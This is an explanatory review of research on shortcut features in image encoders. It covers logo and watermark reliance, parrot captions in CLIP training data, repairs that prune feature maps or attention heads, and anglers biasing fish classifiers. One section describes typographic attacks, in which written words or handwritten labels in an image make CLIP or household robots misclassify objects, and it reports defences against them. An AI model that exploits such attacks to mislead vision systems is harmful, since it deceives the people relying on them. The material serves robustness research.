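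Kauffmann and colleagues note in a footnote that Anders, Weber and colleagues had already shown, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), that models trained with labels rely on logos for the garbage truck class. Models also rely on other marks in ImageNet. According to *SLANT* (2024), which presents a toolkit for finding misleading logos, earlier researchers had shown that models from ResNet-50 to CLIP use a Chinese watermark as a cue for the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) looks for other ImageNet classes with the same problem and warns that networks trained on ImageNet can develop watermark detectors. Training with labels therefore doesn't generally prevent models from relying on such marks, although the supervised baseline in the truck experiment was nearly immune to the truck logo.

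### The same logo on every picture

To test the suspicion on more than a few chosen pairs, Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a text logo onto a copy of every truck picture and used t-SNE to map the copies and originals together. In CLIP's map, pictures with and without the logo formed distinct clusters. In the maps for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised baseline, the logo made no obvious difference. This is better evidence than the X-ray map because every picture appears both with and without the logo, so only the logo can separate the two groups.

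LRP heatmaps of the downstream classifiers showed the same contrast. The classifier built on CLIP used the logo in the lower left corner, while the other three made little use of it.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the 400 test pictures before and after adding a logo similar to the one in the garbage truck class. Each picture accounts for a quarter of a percentage point, so readers can convert the percentages to counts.

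| Encoder | Original pictures | Logo on every picture | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | −18 |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | −1 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 |
| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | −2 |

With the logo in place, CLIP's classifier most often erred by labelling pictures "garbage truck", as the explanation would suggest. These mistakes made up 43 of its 78 errors (55.1%). For the other encoders, the share was below 15%, close to the one in eight expected if errors were spread evenly across the classes. CLIP's share is strong evidence that the logo pushes its classifier towards the "garbage truck" label.

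Those 43 errors exceed the net loss of 18 for two reasons. Some of the classifier's 60 mistakes on the original pictures may already have been "garbage truck" or changed to it. The logo can also only help with the 50 real garbage trucks, which offsets some of the errors it causes elsewhere. The net loss therefore understates how many answers the logo affected.

The effect is still moderate, since the classifier labelled 307 of the 350 pictures of other trucks as something other than a garbage truck despite the logo. In the Ferrari example, pasting in the watermark was enough to change the label, but here the logo is mostly one piece of evidence among several and changes the label only when the rest is weak. The preprint reports no control with a textless patch of the same size, though the stability of the other three encoders makes it unlikely that covering part of the truck caused the loss.

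The preprint's supplement gives inconsistent figures for the original accuracies. Those in its text, 86.6% for CLIP, 85.7% for the supervised baseline, 82.9% for Barlow Twins and 77.7% for SimCLR, are 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than those in its table. The table is more credible because all its figures correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 400, and none of the four in the text does. The text also calls CLIP the worst performer on pictures with the logo. In the table, CLIP loses its lead over the supervised baseline when the logo is added but still comes second, one picture ahead of Barlow Twins and 24 ahead of SimCLR, the other two encoders trained without labels.

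### Removing feature maps that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues next tried to repair the encoder. A layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid of one channel's responses across the picture. They took an early layer, removed the maps that responded most to text, and measured accuracy again.

| Maps removed | Original pictures | Logo on every picture | Correct answers lost to the logo |
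|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0 |

Removing a single map recovered 13 of the 18 correct answers lost to the logo, and removing ten eliminated the logo's effect. Removing 20 also eliminated it, but damaged the encoder so much in other ways that its accuracy on pictures with the logo was hardly higher than before any maps were removed.

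In OpenAI's published code, this early layer has 64 maps, and each response depends on a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, so none of the maps can recognise a word. They probably respond to thin, high-contrast strokes, which later layers combine into letters. Such strokes also occur on ladders, grilles and railings, which may be why removing nearly a third of the maps hurts the recognition of trucks.

The table also suggests that the logo contributed little to CLIP's original accuracy, an inference that Kauffmann and colleagues do not draw. Accuracy on the original pictures stays between 84.8% and 85.2% after the removal of up to ten maps. If the logo had been responsible for much of that accuracy, it should have fallen along with the response to text. The logo was still a weakness when the data changed. The supplement attributes CLIP's high accuracy partly to the logo, but the repair does not support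 that claim.

This makes sense, since the logo can only help with garbage trucks that carry it, and a garbage truck is usually recognisable anyway. However, the preprint describes the classifiers as built on the repaired representations, so they may have learned to use other features in place of the logo. In that case the results show that the classifier did not need the logo, which is slightly weaker than showing that it had hardly used it. Either way, an ordinary test on the original pictures would not have distinguished the faulty encoder from the repaired one.

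The researchers prefer repairing the encoder to repairing each classifier because one repair could benefit every later use, but they tested the repair on only eight kinds of truck. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that several classes shared the filters that responded to a watermark in a network trained on ImageNet labels. They warn that removing such filters altogether may harm classes that make valid use of them, so correcting one class at a time might be better. This concern is greater for a general-purpose encoder, because someone may later need the removed filters, for example to find street signs.

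### Captions that repeat the words in a picture

According to Kauffmann and colleagues, CLIP responds to text because printed words often helped it match pictures to captions during training. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) had already used text-recognition software to measure how often the words in a picture also appear in its caption. They studied LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly two billion captioned web pictures.

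| LAION-2B | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 1,985 million | 100% |
| Pictures containing text | 1,084 million | 54.6% |
| Pictures containing at least one word of their caption | 664 million | 33.4% |

Overall, 15.4% of the words in the captions also appeared in the picture. The share rises to 30.5% with looser matching that allows for the software's spelling mistakes. Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat words from the picture "parrot captions". A typical example is a book cover captioned with its title. A network can match the cover to its caption without representing anything in the picture except the title.

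OpenAI trained the CLIP encoder in the truck experiment on its own collection, so these counts do not describe that encoder's training data. LAION's makers later used the encoder to discard pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.28. If CLIP scores captions higher when they repeat printed words, this filter will have kept too many of them. Conceptual 12M, a smaller web collection built without CLIP, gives a fairer indication. In it, 37.1% of the pictures contained text, and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the picture, or 16.8% with looser matching. Parrot captions are therefore common even without CLIP filtering, though only about half as common as in LAION-2B.

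Lin and colleagues then tested whether OpenAI's encoder depends on the printed words. They used software to paint over text in the pictures and measured how the similarity between picture and caption changed. Painting over all text lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control for the damage to the image, they painted over areas where other pictures had text, which lowered it only to 0.326. When they covered just the words that also occurred in the caption, the average fell to 0.299, against 0.334 for the matching control. So nearly all of the drop came from these shared words.

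The most informative step was training new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B. The figures below show ImageNet accuracy, without training on ImageNet labels, for the ResNet-50 version, which has the same general design as the model in the truck experiment.

| Training pictures | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| Only pictures without text | 22.8% | 40.9% |
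| Only pictures with text | 7.1% | 12.9% |

Training on pictures with text made the models better at matching printed words to written ones and much worse at recognising objects. Text in a picture does little harm to object recognition unless the caption repeats it. Lin and colleagues trained one model on 3 million pictures whose text shared no word with their captions, and it reached 19.3%, nearly as good as the model trained on the random selection. Another model, trained on pictures that contained every word of their captions, reached 1.2%. When the caption repeats the text, the network can lower its training loss without learning about the object.

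This is good evidence for where CLIP's response to text comes from, although it doesn't involve trucks or the garbage truck logo. It is also compatible with a result in which training on images and text made a network less reliant on watermarks. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) trained networks on chest X-rays with added watermarks that revealed the diagnosis. When the watermarks later pointed to the wrong diagnosis, an ordinary network failed, with an AUC of 0.012. A network first trained on images and text, as CLIP is, also used the watermarks, but it relied on them less and often gave the correct diagnosis despite them. Perhaps the text it learned from described the patient and not the marks on the scan, so it contained no parrot captions.

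Parrot captions are useful for training models that need to read. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a related type of model that can answer questions about pictures. Compared with training without text, training only on pictures with text raised its accuracy on questions about printed words from 13.7% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on general questions about photographs from 71.2% to 68.9%.

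### Suppressing the attention heads that respond to text

The classifier in the truck experiment was trained on labeled pictures, so it can learn to connect a logo with garbage trucks when the two occur together in those pictures, even if the logo does not spell "garbage truck". CLIP can also classify without such training, by comparing a picture's representation with the representations of phrases such as "a photo of a garbage truck". Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found in *From What to How* that this approach is more robust to accidental correlations in a dataset than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image representations. In their study of skin lesions, the trained classifier amplified the influence of irrelevant background features. The truck experiment therefore used the more vulnerable of these two methods, though it is also a very common one.

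Comparing pictures with phrases has a different weakness. If a picture of a cat contains the word "goose", CLIP may label it a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, recounts that a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label says. It also cites SCAM, a benchmark of such pictures, on which 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% in accuracy.

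A group at the University of Virginia has been trying to find the parts of CLIP responsible for this. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues showed in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* that adjusting a few components can reduce the problem without retraining the encoder. Their November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, covers five CLIP encoders of increasing size.

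These encoders are transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and adds one extra element, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and ends up as the picture's representation. In each layer several attention heads decide where the class token gets its information. If head $i$ gives weight $a_t$ to element $t$, and $v_t$ is what that element has to offer, the head contributes

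$$\sum_t a_t v_t ,$$

followed by a fixed linear transformation. The weights add up to one.

To find the heads that respond to text, Liu and colleagues took the heads in the last fifth of each encoder's layers and broke down each head's output into many simpler components, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They gave each component two scores. The clarity score measures the similarity among the pictures that activate the component most strongly. A component for Siamese cats gets a high score, while one for printed text gets a low score because its pictures have little in common except the text. For the text attribution score, they added a strip with a word to one edge of each picture and measured how much of the component's activation came from the patches with the word. A head's score is the average over its components.

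In the heads with the most text-like scores, they set the class token's weight on itself to one and its weights on all patches to zero, so these heads can no longer pass on anything from the patches. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five encoders.

| Test pictures | Unchanged encoder | Heads chosen by text attribution | Heads chosen by clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, no added text | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
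| RTA-100, mixed attacks | 55.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Disentangling, sticky notes | 45.6% | 75.8% | 82.4% |
| PAINT, sticky notes | 55.1% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-100 with words edited in | 57.7% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for one encoder on the first set of sticky notes. That set has only 171 pictures and PAINT has 110, so the exact figures for both are uncertain. The average loss on ordinary pictures was a point or less, but the largest encoder lost 3.3 points when Liu and colleagues chose heads by clarity. Switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong for a picture reduced that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the gain.

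For each encoder, Liu and colleagues also switched off 20 random sets of heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity. On pictures with words, the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the encoder, and on ordinary pictures they lowered it by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The chosen heads did better than the best random set in every encoder, though by just 0.2 points in the largest one. Kauffmann and colleagues report no such comparison for the truck experiment. The rapid recovery after removing a single feature map suggests that they found the right ones, but a comparison with random maps would have settled the question.

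The two repairs are not interchangeable. Liu and colleagues' method would need changes before it could be applied to the CLIP encoder in the truck experiment, a ResNet-50 with an attention layer only at the very end. They tested the method on words that name the wrong object, not on a meaningless logo that a trained classifier has learned to associate with one class. One of their findings suggests that the method might still help with logos. When they replaced the words on the strips with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in the smallest encoder and remained similar in a larger one. The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it means anything.

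Liu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing these heads removes some of the encoders' ability to read text in a scene, but they leave measuring that loss to later work. They also switched off text-related heads in the image encoders of three vision-language models. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose modestly for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but did not improve significantly for InternVL3.5.

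### Removing the mark before training

Both repairs change a finished encoder but leave its training data unchanged. If the encoder is later trained further on similar data, other feature maps or heads could start doing what the removed ones did. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, October 2026) describes DictXAI, a method that removes the mark from the training pictures instead. Müller and Montavon worked on both this paper and the truck study.

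The method represents a picture $x$ as a sum of a few elements from a fixed dictionary, such as short strokes at different positions. It looks for weights $\alpha_j$ on the dictionary elements $d_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\| \sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j| .$$

The first term keeps the sum close to the picture. The second pushes most weights to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly. LRP or a similar method can then divide the model's output among the dictionary elements rather than single pixels. Once the elements that make up a watermark are identified, subtracting $\alpha_j d_j$ for each of them removes the watermark and leaves most of the picture intact.

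Schnake and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. In three separate experiments, they marked every training picture of a 6 with a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature. They trained small networks on the marked pictures, used the explanations to remove the elements that overlapped most with the mark, and trained new networks on the cleaned pictures. In the final test, the mark appeared equally often on all ten digits, so a network that still relied on it would make mistakes.

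For the stripe, the new networks came within 0.7 points of the accuracy of networks trained on unmarked pictures. They matched that accuracy for the dotted line and came within 0.2 points of it for the signature. The best results came from removing only 1.0% to 5.8% of the dictionary elements. Heatmaps of the new networks no longer showed visible reliance on the mark. Several competing methods left traces or damaged the digits, and for the stripe and the dotted line they did no better than leaving the pictures unchanged.

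On these digits, removing the mark from the input did keep the shortcut from returning by another route inside the network, because a network cannot learn to use a mark that is absent from its training pictures. Schnake and colleagues also write that cleaning the data permanently prevents shortcuts from coming back in any model trained on it later. Their experiment supports this broader claim only under favourable conditions. They told the method exactly where the mark was, each dataset contained a single planted mark, and the networks were small. A network can also learn a different shortcut that nobody has removed, as happened when DeGrave and colleagues cropped the text out of chest X-rays and found no improvement at outside hospitals.

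Schnake and colleagues did not test CLIP, and scaling up would be difficult because, as they note, the number of dictionary elements needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input. Cleaning the truck pictures alone would also only partly fix the problem. Training on them would give a classifier no basis for connecting the logo with garbage trucks, but CLIP would still represent text prominently, and a logo in a new picture could shift the representation in ways that affect the classifier's output.

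The closest existing test for CLIP itself, by Lin and colleagues, is cruder because it discards whole pictures. They removed every picture in LAION-2B in which their software detected text, applied some further quality filters, and trained a new CLIP model on the remaining 107 million. They then showed the model single words printed on a blank background and computed the similarity between each picture and its word. The average was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The new model still responded somewhat to text, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their software missed some of the text in the training pictures.

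The new model reached 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, but it was trained on about a quarter as many images. The lack of text in those images is unlikely to explain the gap, because in smaller experiments with equal numbers of images, training only on images without text improved accuracy.

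## People in fish photographs with SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues found that all three encoders' similarity scores for fish photographs depended on the people in them, whereas the logo on garbage trucks had misled mainly the classifier built on CLIP. Anglers often pose with their catch, so a classifier can learn to associate people with certain species. On test pictures chosen to weaken that clue, Barlow Twins' accuracy fell by 7.5 points, while CLIP's fell only slightly more than that of a network trained with labels.

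### Sixteen kinds of fish

ImageNet has sixteen fish classes. People appear most often in six of them: barracouta, coho, tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray. The other ten are goldfish, eel, puffer, lionfish, anemone fish, rock beauty, electric ray and three kinds of shark. As with the trucks, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its representations.

In pairs of coho pictures, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to the anglers' faces and the SimCLR and Barlow Twins scores to the anglers' bodies. LRP heatmaps of the downstream classifiers, again for selected coho pictures, highlighted the same regions. Only the supervised baseline's heatmaps centred on the fish.

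The classifier heatmaps show what raised the score for the correct class, but a classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest. If a face adds 2 to the scores of all six classes in which people are common, it raises those six relative to the other ten without changing the order among the six. A heatmap for "coho" would therefore highlight the face even if features of the fish determined the choice between coho and tench.

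In the t-SNE maps, pictures with people lay close together for every model. This is weaker evidence than the truck map, for which the researchers had pasted a logo onto a copy of every picture. Here they coloured the points for existing photographs by whether a person was present. An encoder that recognised species and ignored people would still group many anglers together, because it would place coho pictures near each other and many of those show a person holding the fish.

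### Accuracy with and without people

Kauffmann and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an object detector trained on everyday photographs, to find the pictures with people. They then reweighted these pictures so that they counted as at most ten per class. If 40 coho pictures contain people, for example, each counts as a quarter of a picture, while four lionfish pictures with people each count in full. This makes a person a much weaker clue to the species, but still a clue, since a class with four such pictures counts for less than a class with ten. The researchers changed only the test set, not the classifiers.

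| Encoder | All pictures | With people, reweighted | Without people | Change with people | Change without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% | −2.7 | −4.0 |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | −3.6 | −3.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% | −7.5 | −2.0 |
| Supervised baseline | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% | −2.0 | −4.3 |

Barlow Twins is the only encoder that does worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them. SimCLR does about equally well on both, and CLIP and the supervised baseline do slightly better with people. Kauffmann and colleagues call a loss of three points or more severe. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have severe losses on the pictures with people. CLIP, SimCLR and the baseline have severe losses on the pictures without people, where the baseline's loss is the largest.

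The sixteen classes contribute at most ten pictures each, or no more than 160 in total. CLIP's loss of 2.7 points therefore corresponds to about four pictures and Barlow Twins' loss to about twelve. The differences between CLIP, SimCLR and the baseline could easily be due to chance.

Reweighting itself also affects the scores. All four classifiers do worse than their average on pictures without people. If those figures are plain shares of correct answers, the classifiers must do better than average on pictures with people before reweighting. If 40% of all the pictures contain people, CLIP's classifier and the baseline's would get about 93% of those right, SimCLR's 88% and Barlow Twins' 86%. Reweighting would then lower all four scores by 8 to 11 points. On that assumption, Barlow Twins stands out mostly because the presence of people raised its accuracy less to begin with.

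This makes the baseline's stability look less impressive than it does from the loss of 2.0 points alone, but it doesn't prove that the baseline uses people as a clue. A fish held up in daylight may be easier to recognise than one under water, and reweighting shifts the test towards species that may be harder for other reasons.

The heatmaps highlighted people as clearly for CLIP as for Barlow Twins, yet CLIP's loss was close to the baseline's. One possible reason comes from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which compared the representations of objects, of backgrounds and of the two combined. In CLIP and the related encoder SigLIP2, the representation of the combined picture was close to a sum of the other two, and closer than in supervised or self-supervised encoders. If a person likewise adds a fairly constant amount to CLIP's representation, a linear classifier can largely cancel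 it, provided that doing so helps on the training pictures. Nobody has tested this on the fish pictures.

### Mistakes that favour six species

The pattern of errors supports the researchers' account more strongly than the overall accuracy does. On the images with people, more than 70% of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of the six classes in which people are most common, compared with 55.4% for the supervised baseline. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives the following breakdown, assuming both are weighted the same way.

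| Encoder | All errors | Wrongly assigned to one of the six classes | Wrongly assigned to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 21.4% | more than 15.0% | less than 6.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 24.4% | more than 17.1% | less than 7.3% |
| Supervised baseline | 15.8% | 8.8% | 7.0% |

The three classifiers make about the same number of errors outside the six classes. Nearly all the additional errors that SimCLR and Barlow Twins make compared with CLIP are within those classes, as expected if a person in the picture makes the two classifiers more likely to predict species that anglers hold.

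Another possible explanation is that an encoder represents fish less precisely, which would lead to more of these errors even if it ignored people. Several of the six classes are long-bodied fish that are easy to confuse. Mistaking a coho for a tench counts as an error of this kind, although an angler in the picture is no reason to prefer one to the other. Evenly spread errors would put at most 40% in these classes, because they account for at most six of the fifteen wrong answers for each picture. The baseline is also well above 40%, perhaps because of such confusions. Counting only the errors on pictures from the other ten classes would separate the two explanations.

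### A baseline that had already learned the species

As with the trucks, the comparison favours the supervised baseline, which had already learned these classes from ImageNet labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins also trained on ImageNet pictures, but without the labels. The baseline's heatmaps are good evidence that fish labels teach a network to represent fish, but little evidence of how a supervised encoder would handle species it had no labels for, which is the task the other three encoders faced.

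A fairer comparison would train the baseline on ImageNet without the fish classes and then fit the same linear classifier. If its heatmaps also highlighted the anglers instead of the fish, the weakness would apply to any encoder used on a task it wasn't trained for, whether or not its training used labels. If they stayed on the fish, Kauffmann and colleagues would have a much stronger case against training without labels.

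Even with this advantage, the baseline does not beat CLIP on pictures without people, and it leads Barlow Twins by only 0.8 points. Guessing among sixteen classes would give about 6% accuracy, so the accuracies of around 80% must come from the fish or their surroundings. The researchers describe the three encoders as unresponsive to fish features. That may be true of the chosen pictures, where the encoders can respond to a person instead, but it can hardly be true of fish pictures in general unless the classifiers rely almost entirely on the water and the plants.

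Kauffmann and colleagues accept that detecting people is useful for many tasks, but object to the neglect of the fish. Whether this neglect does harm depends on where someone uses the classifier. In an app for anglers, nearly every picture contains a person, so a person's presence cannot favour one species over another if nearly all the training pictures contain people too. Barlow Twins does better than SimCLR on underwater surveys, which have no people in them. The neglect does harm when people appear with some species in training and with others in use, for example when an aquarium applies the classifier to visitors' photographs.

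A user could also reweight the classifier's training pictures so that a person's presence is a poor predictor of fish. The preprint reports no such test for fish. It would have shown whether the encoders still contain enough information about the fish for a classifier to recognize them without relying on the angler.

### Why random crops might favour the angler

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the focus on bodies to random cropping. The person fills the middle of a typical angler picture, so both crops that an encoder must match will usually contain part of a jacket or an arm, while one may miss the fish. Clothing therefore identifies the photograph more reliably than the fish does. For CLIP, they point to captions instead, because faces and other identifying features often help match a picture to its text.

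The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not retrain any encoder with different crops to test it. It also doesn't explain why the losses of SimCLR and Barlow Twins differ by a factor of two, even though the two methods crop in much the same way and have similar heatmaps. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) cropped around objects instead of anywhere in the scene, which improved classification, detection and segmentation on several datasets. This result does not settle whether an encoder would represent the fish or the angler, since both are objects.

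The experiment closest to photographs of a person with a fish uses two handwritten digits of different sizes. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed the digits at random on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained one network with SimCLR and another with labels, using the same cropping for both, and measured how well a linear classifier on each network's features could read the small digit on its own.

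| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, $\tau$ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, $\tau$ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

The large digit remained easy to read throughout, but at the higher temperature the small one became almost as hard to read as with an untrained network. SimCLR performed well with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in the picture was not itself the problem.

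This is clear evidence that a dominant object can crowd out a smaller one, and that cropping alone does not explain the effect, since the network trained with labels saw the same kind of crops. But the small digit became only slightly harder to read until the other was more than twice as wide, and it became nearly unreadable only when the other was three times as wide, or nine times its area. A salmon in an angler's hands is often much larger than that in proportion. The comparison with supervised training has the same weakness as the fish baseline, because digit labels teach a network to read digits.

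### Features that the loss can do without

Chen, Luo and Li also offer a reason for the crowding out. An encoder needs only a few features to tell a picture's partner from the rest of the batch. With $n$ independent yes-or-no features it can distinguish up to $2^n$ pictures, so twelve are enough in principle for a batch of 4,096. Once the encoder has them, further features reduce the loss very little. An angler's clothes, build and posture could supply many of those twelve.

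In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each picture as extra channels and kept it the same in both copies. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning anything useful about the picture itself. Larger batches are a poor remedy, because the necessary batch size grows exponentially with the number of bits. BYOL, which does not compare a picture with other pictures, had the same problem in a preliminary test. The experiments did not include Barlow Twins, the encoder with the largest loss on the fish pictures, because it did not exist yet.

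Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved a related result about this type of loss in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*. If features are evenly distributed and there is an unlimited number of other pictures for comparison, an encoder that distinguishes a given feature and one that ignores it completely can both reach the lowest possible loss. Longer or better optimisation therefore cannot guarantee that an encoder will represent the fish.

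They then trained 33 encoders with SimCLR on artificial pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. Lowering the temperature, or choosing comparison pictures that were harder to tell apart, reduced errors on shape and texture but increased errors on colour. By analogy, such a change might strengthen an encoder's response to fish and weaken its response to people, which would help with this task but harm others.

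To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues made the matching task harder in a different way. Let $s^+$ be the similarity between the two copies of a picture and $s_i^-$ the similarity to another picture $i$. Their additional loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}} .$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ makes the true partner look less similar and all the others look more similar. Features that were just sufficient to pick out the partner no longer suffice, which pushes the encoder to learn more of them. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one improved accuracy on colour, shape and texture together, at all three temperatures tested. The benefit was smaller on real photographs. With 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% for MoCo-v2, a method similar to SimCLR.

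### Blood vessels in brain tissue

In the digit and colour experiments, the researchers added the competing features to the data, but *CytoNet* (Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues, 2025) found competing features already present in images of the human brain. The team wanted an encoder that could help identify 113 areas of the cerebral cortex from the arrangement of cells in microscope images. Classifiers built on SimCLR did poorly, often worse than a network trained from scratch on the labelled images. Images with similar SimCLR representations shared tissue shapes and blood vessel patterns rather than brain areas.

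The usual alterations leave blood vessels recognisable, so SimCLR can use them to match two copies of an image. Schiffer and colleagues therefore stopped using altered copies. They trained their own encoder, CytoNet, to give similar representations to images from nearby places in the cortex, even when the images came from different brains. For two images at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$, the weight of the pair in the loss is

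$$\omega_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|p_i - p_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Neighbouring images tend to share their cell structure but not their blood vessels, so the vessels no longer identify the partner. On brains that the encoders and classifiers had not seen in training, the best versions of CytoNet reached an F1 score of 0.32, averaged over the brain areas. The best of the existing general-purpose and pathology encoders reached 0.12.

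The fish case lacks this kind of retraining. The team changed which images count as a pair, and the encoder learned different features. But a new objective can also introduce a new shortcut. CytoNet's representations predict how far forward in the brain an image lies, and Schiffer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect staining that varies between tissue sections.

### Objects that often appear together

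Random crops may also link anglers and fish in a way that crowding out does not explain. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) sampled a million pairs of crops from ImageNet and labeled each crop with a standard classifier. With the usual settings, about 15% of the pairs seemed to show different things, such as a mug and some food. When one crop shows the angler and the other the fish, training pushes their representations together, so the encoder learns to represent the two alike rather than to ignore the fish.

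To look for such associations, Aubret and colleagues cut single objects out of photographs and checked whether objects that often occur together had similar representations. The association was usually strongest in the projection head, the extra network that designers discard after training. For BYOL, the rank correlation between the similarity of two objects' representations and how often the objects occur together was 0.22 in the projection head and 0.04 in the encoder. The encoder alone may therefore contain much less of the association between anglers and fish. The heatmaps from Kauffmann and colleagues cannot show how much remains, because every highlighted picture contained both a person and a fish.

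Associations of this kind can even help. Aubret and colleagues randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 300 groups and trained SimCLR and another method, DINO, with some pairs taken from two different classes in the same group. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 5.52 points with 30% of such pairs, but fell again with more. However, the researchers needed the class labels to form the groups, so training received some information about the classes that ordinary photographs of anglers with fish would not provide.

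### Swapping backgrounds in training and in testing

Encoders can rely on whatever surrounds an object, such as the person behind a fish. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, retrained three encoders that learn from altered copies of an image and replaced the background in some copies. In the shorter training runs, ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.5% for MoCo-v2, from 72.7% to 73.9% for BYOL and from 72.2% to 73.6% for SwAV. The best variant for MoCo-v2 gave the two copies different backgrounds and added a different picture with the same background as one of them, so an encoder that relied on backgrounds would match the wrong pictures.

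The same replacements did not improve supervised training or RotNet, a network that learns without labels by predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Matching altered copies therefore seems to encourage this reliance more than the absence of labels does, which fits Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The replacements would not necessarily fix the fish problem. Ryali and colleagues note that their automatic masks can keep several foreground objects, so the angler might stay in the picture along with the fish.

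Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, compared three training objectives by using each to train the same image network on the same 92 million captioned pictures. The first was CLIP's. The second, SigLIP, evaluates each pairing of picture and text separately. The third, their own LeVLJEPA, predicts the caption's representation from the picture's and the picture's from the caption's, without using mismatched pairs. They then trained a linear classifier on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes, and tested it on objects pasted onto new backgrounds.

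| Training objective | Original pictures | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Loss between the two backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 |

Pasting an object onto another background of the same class lowers the score by 6 to 7 points, though visible edges and other flaws may cause some of that drop. Using a background associated with the wrong class lowers the score by another 11 to 12 points. Kuhn and colleagues describe LeVLJEPA as less sensitive to backgrounds because its total drop is the smallest, but SigLIP drops slightly less in this second step.

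Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning method more than the data, but in this test three methods trained on the same data had nearly the same weakness. The pictures used to train the classifier could also cause much of it, since objects and backgrounds are correlated in them too. But all three methods learn from captions, so the comparison doesn't apply to SimCLR or Barlow Twins.

Average losses can hide large differences between classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings, from beaches to kitchens. Without further training, CLIP lost an average of 23.78 points when classifying the images among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The loss was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The test with people is too small to measure such differences reliably, because no fish class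 contributes more than ten pictures.

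## Borders, wood grain and corner watermarks in anomaly detectors

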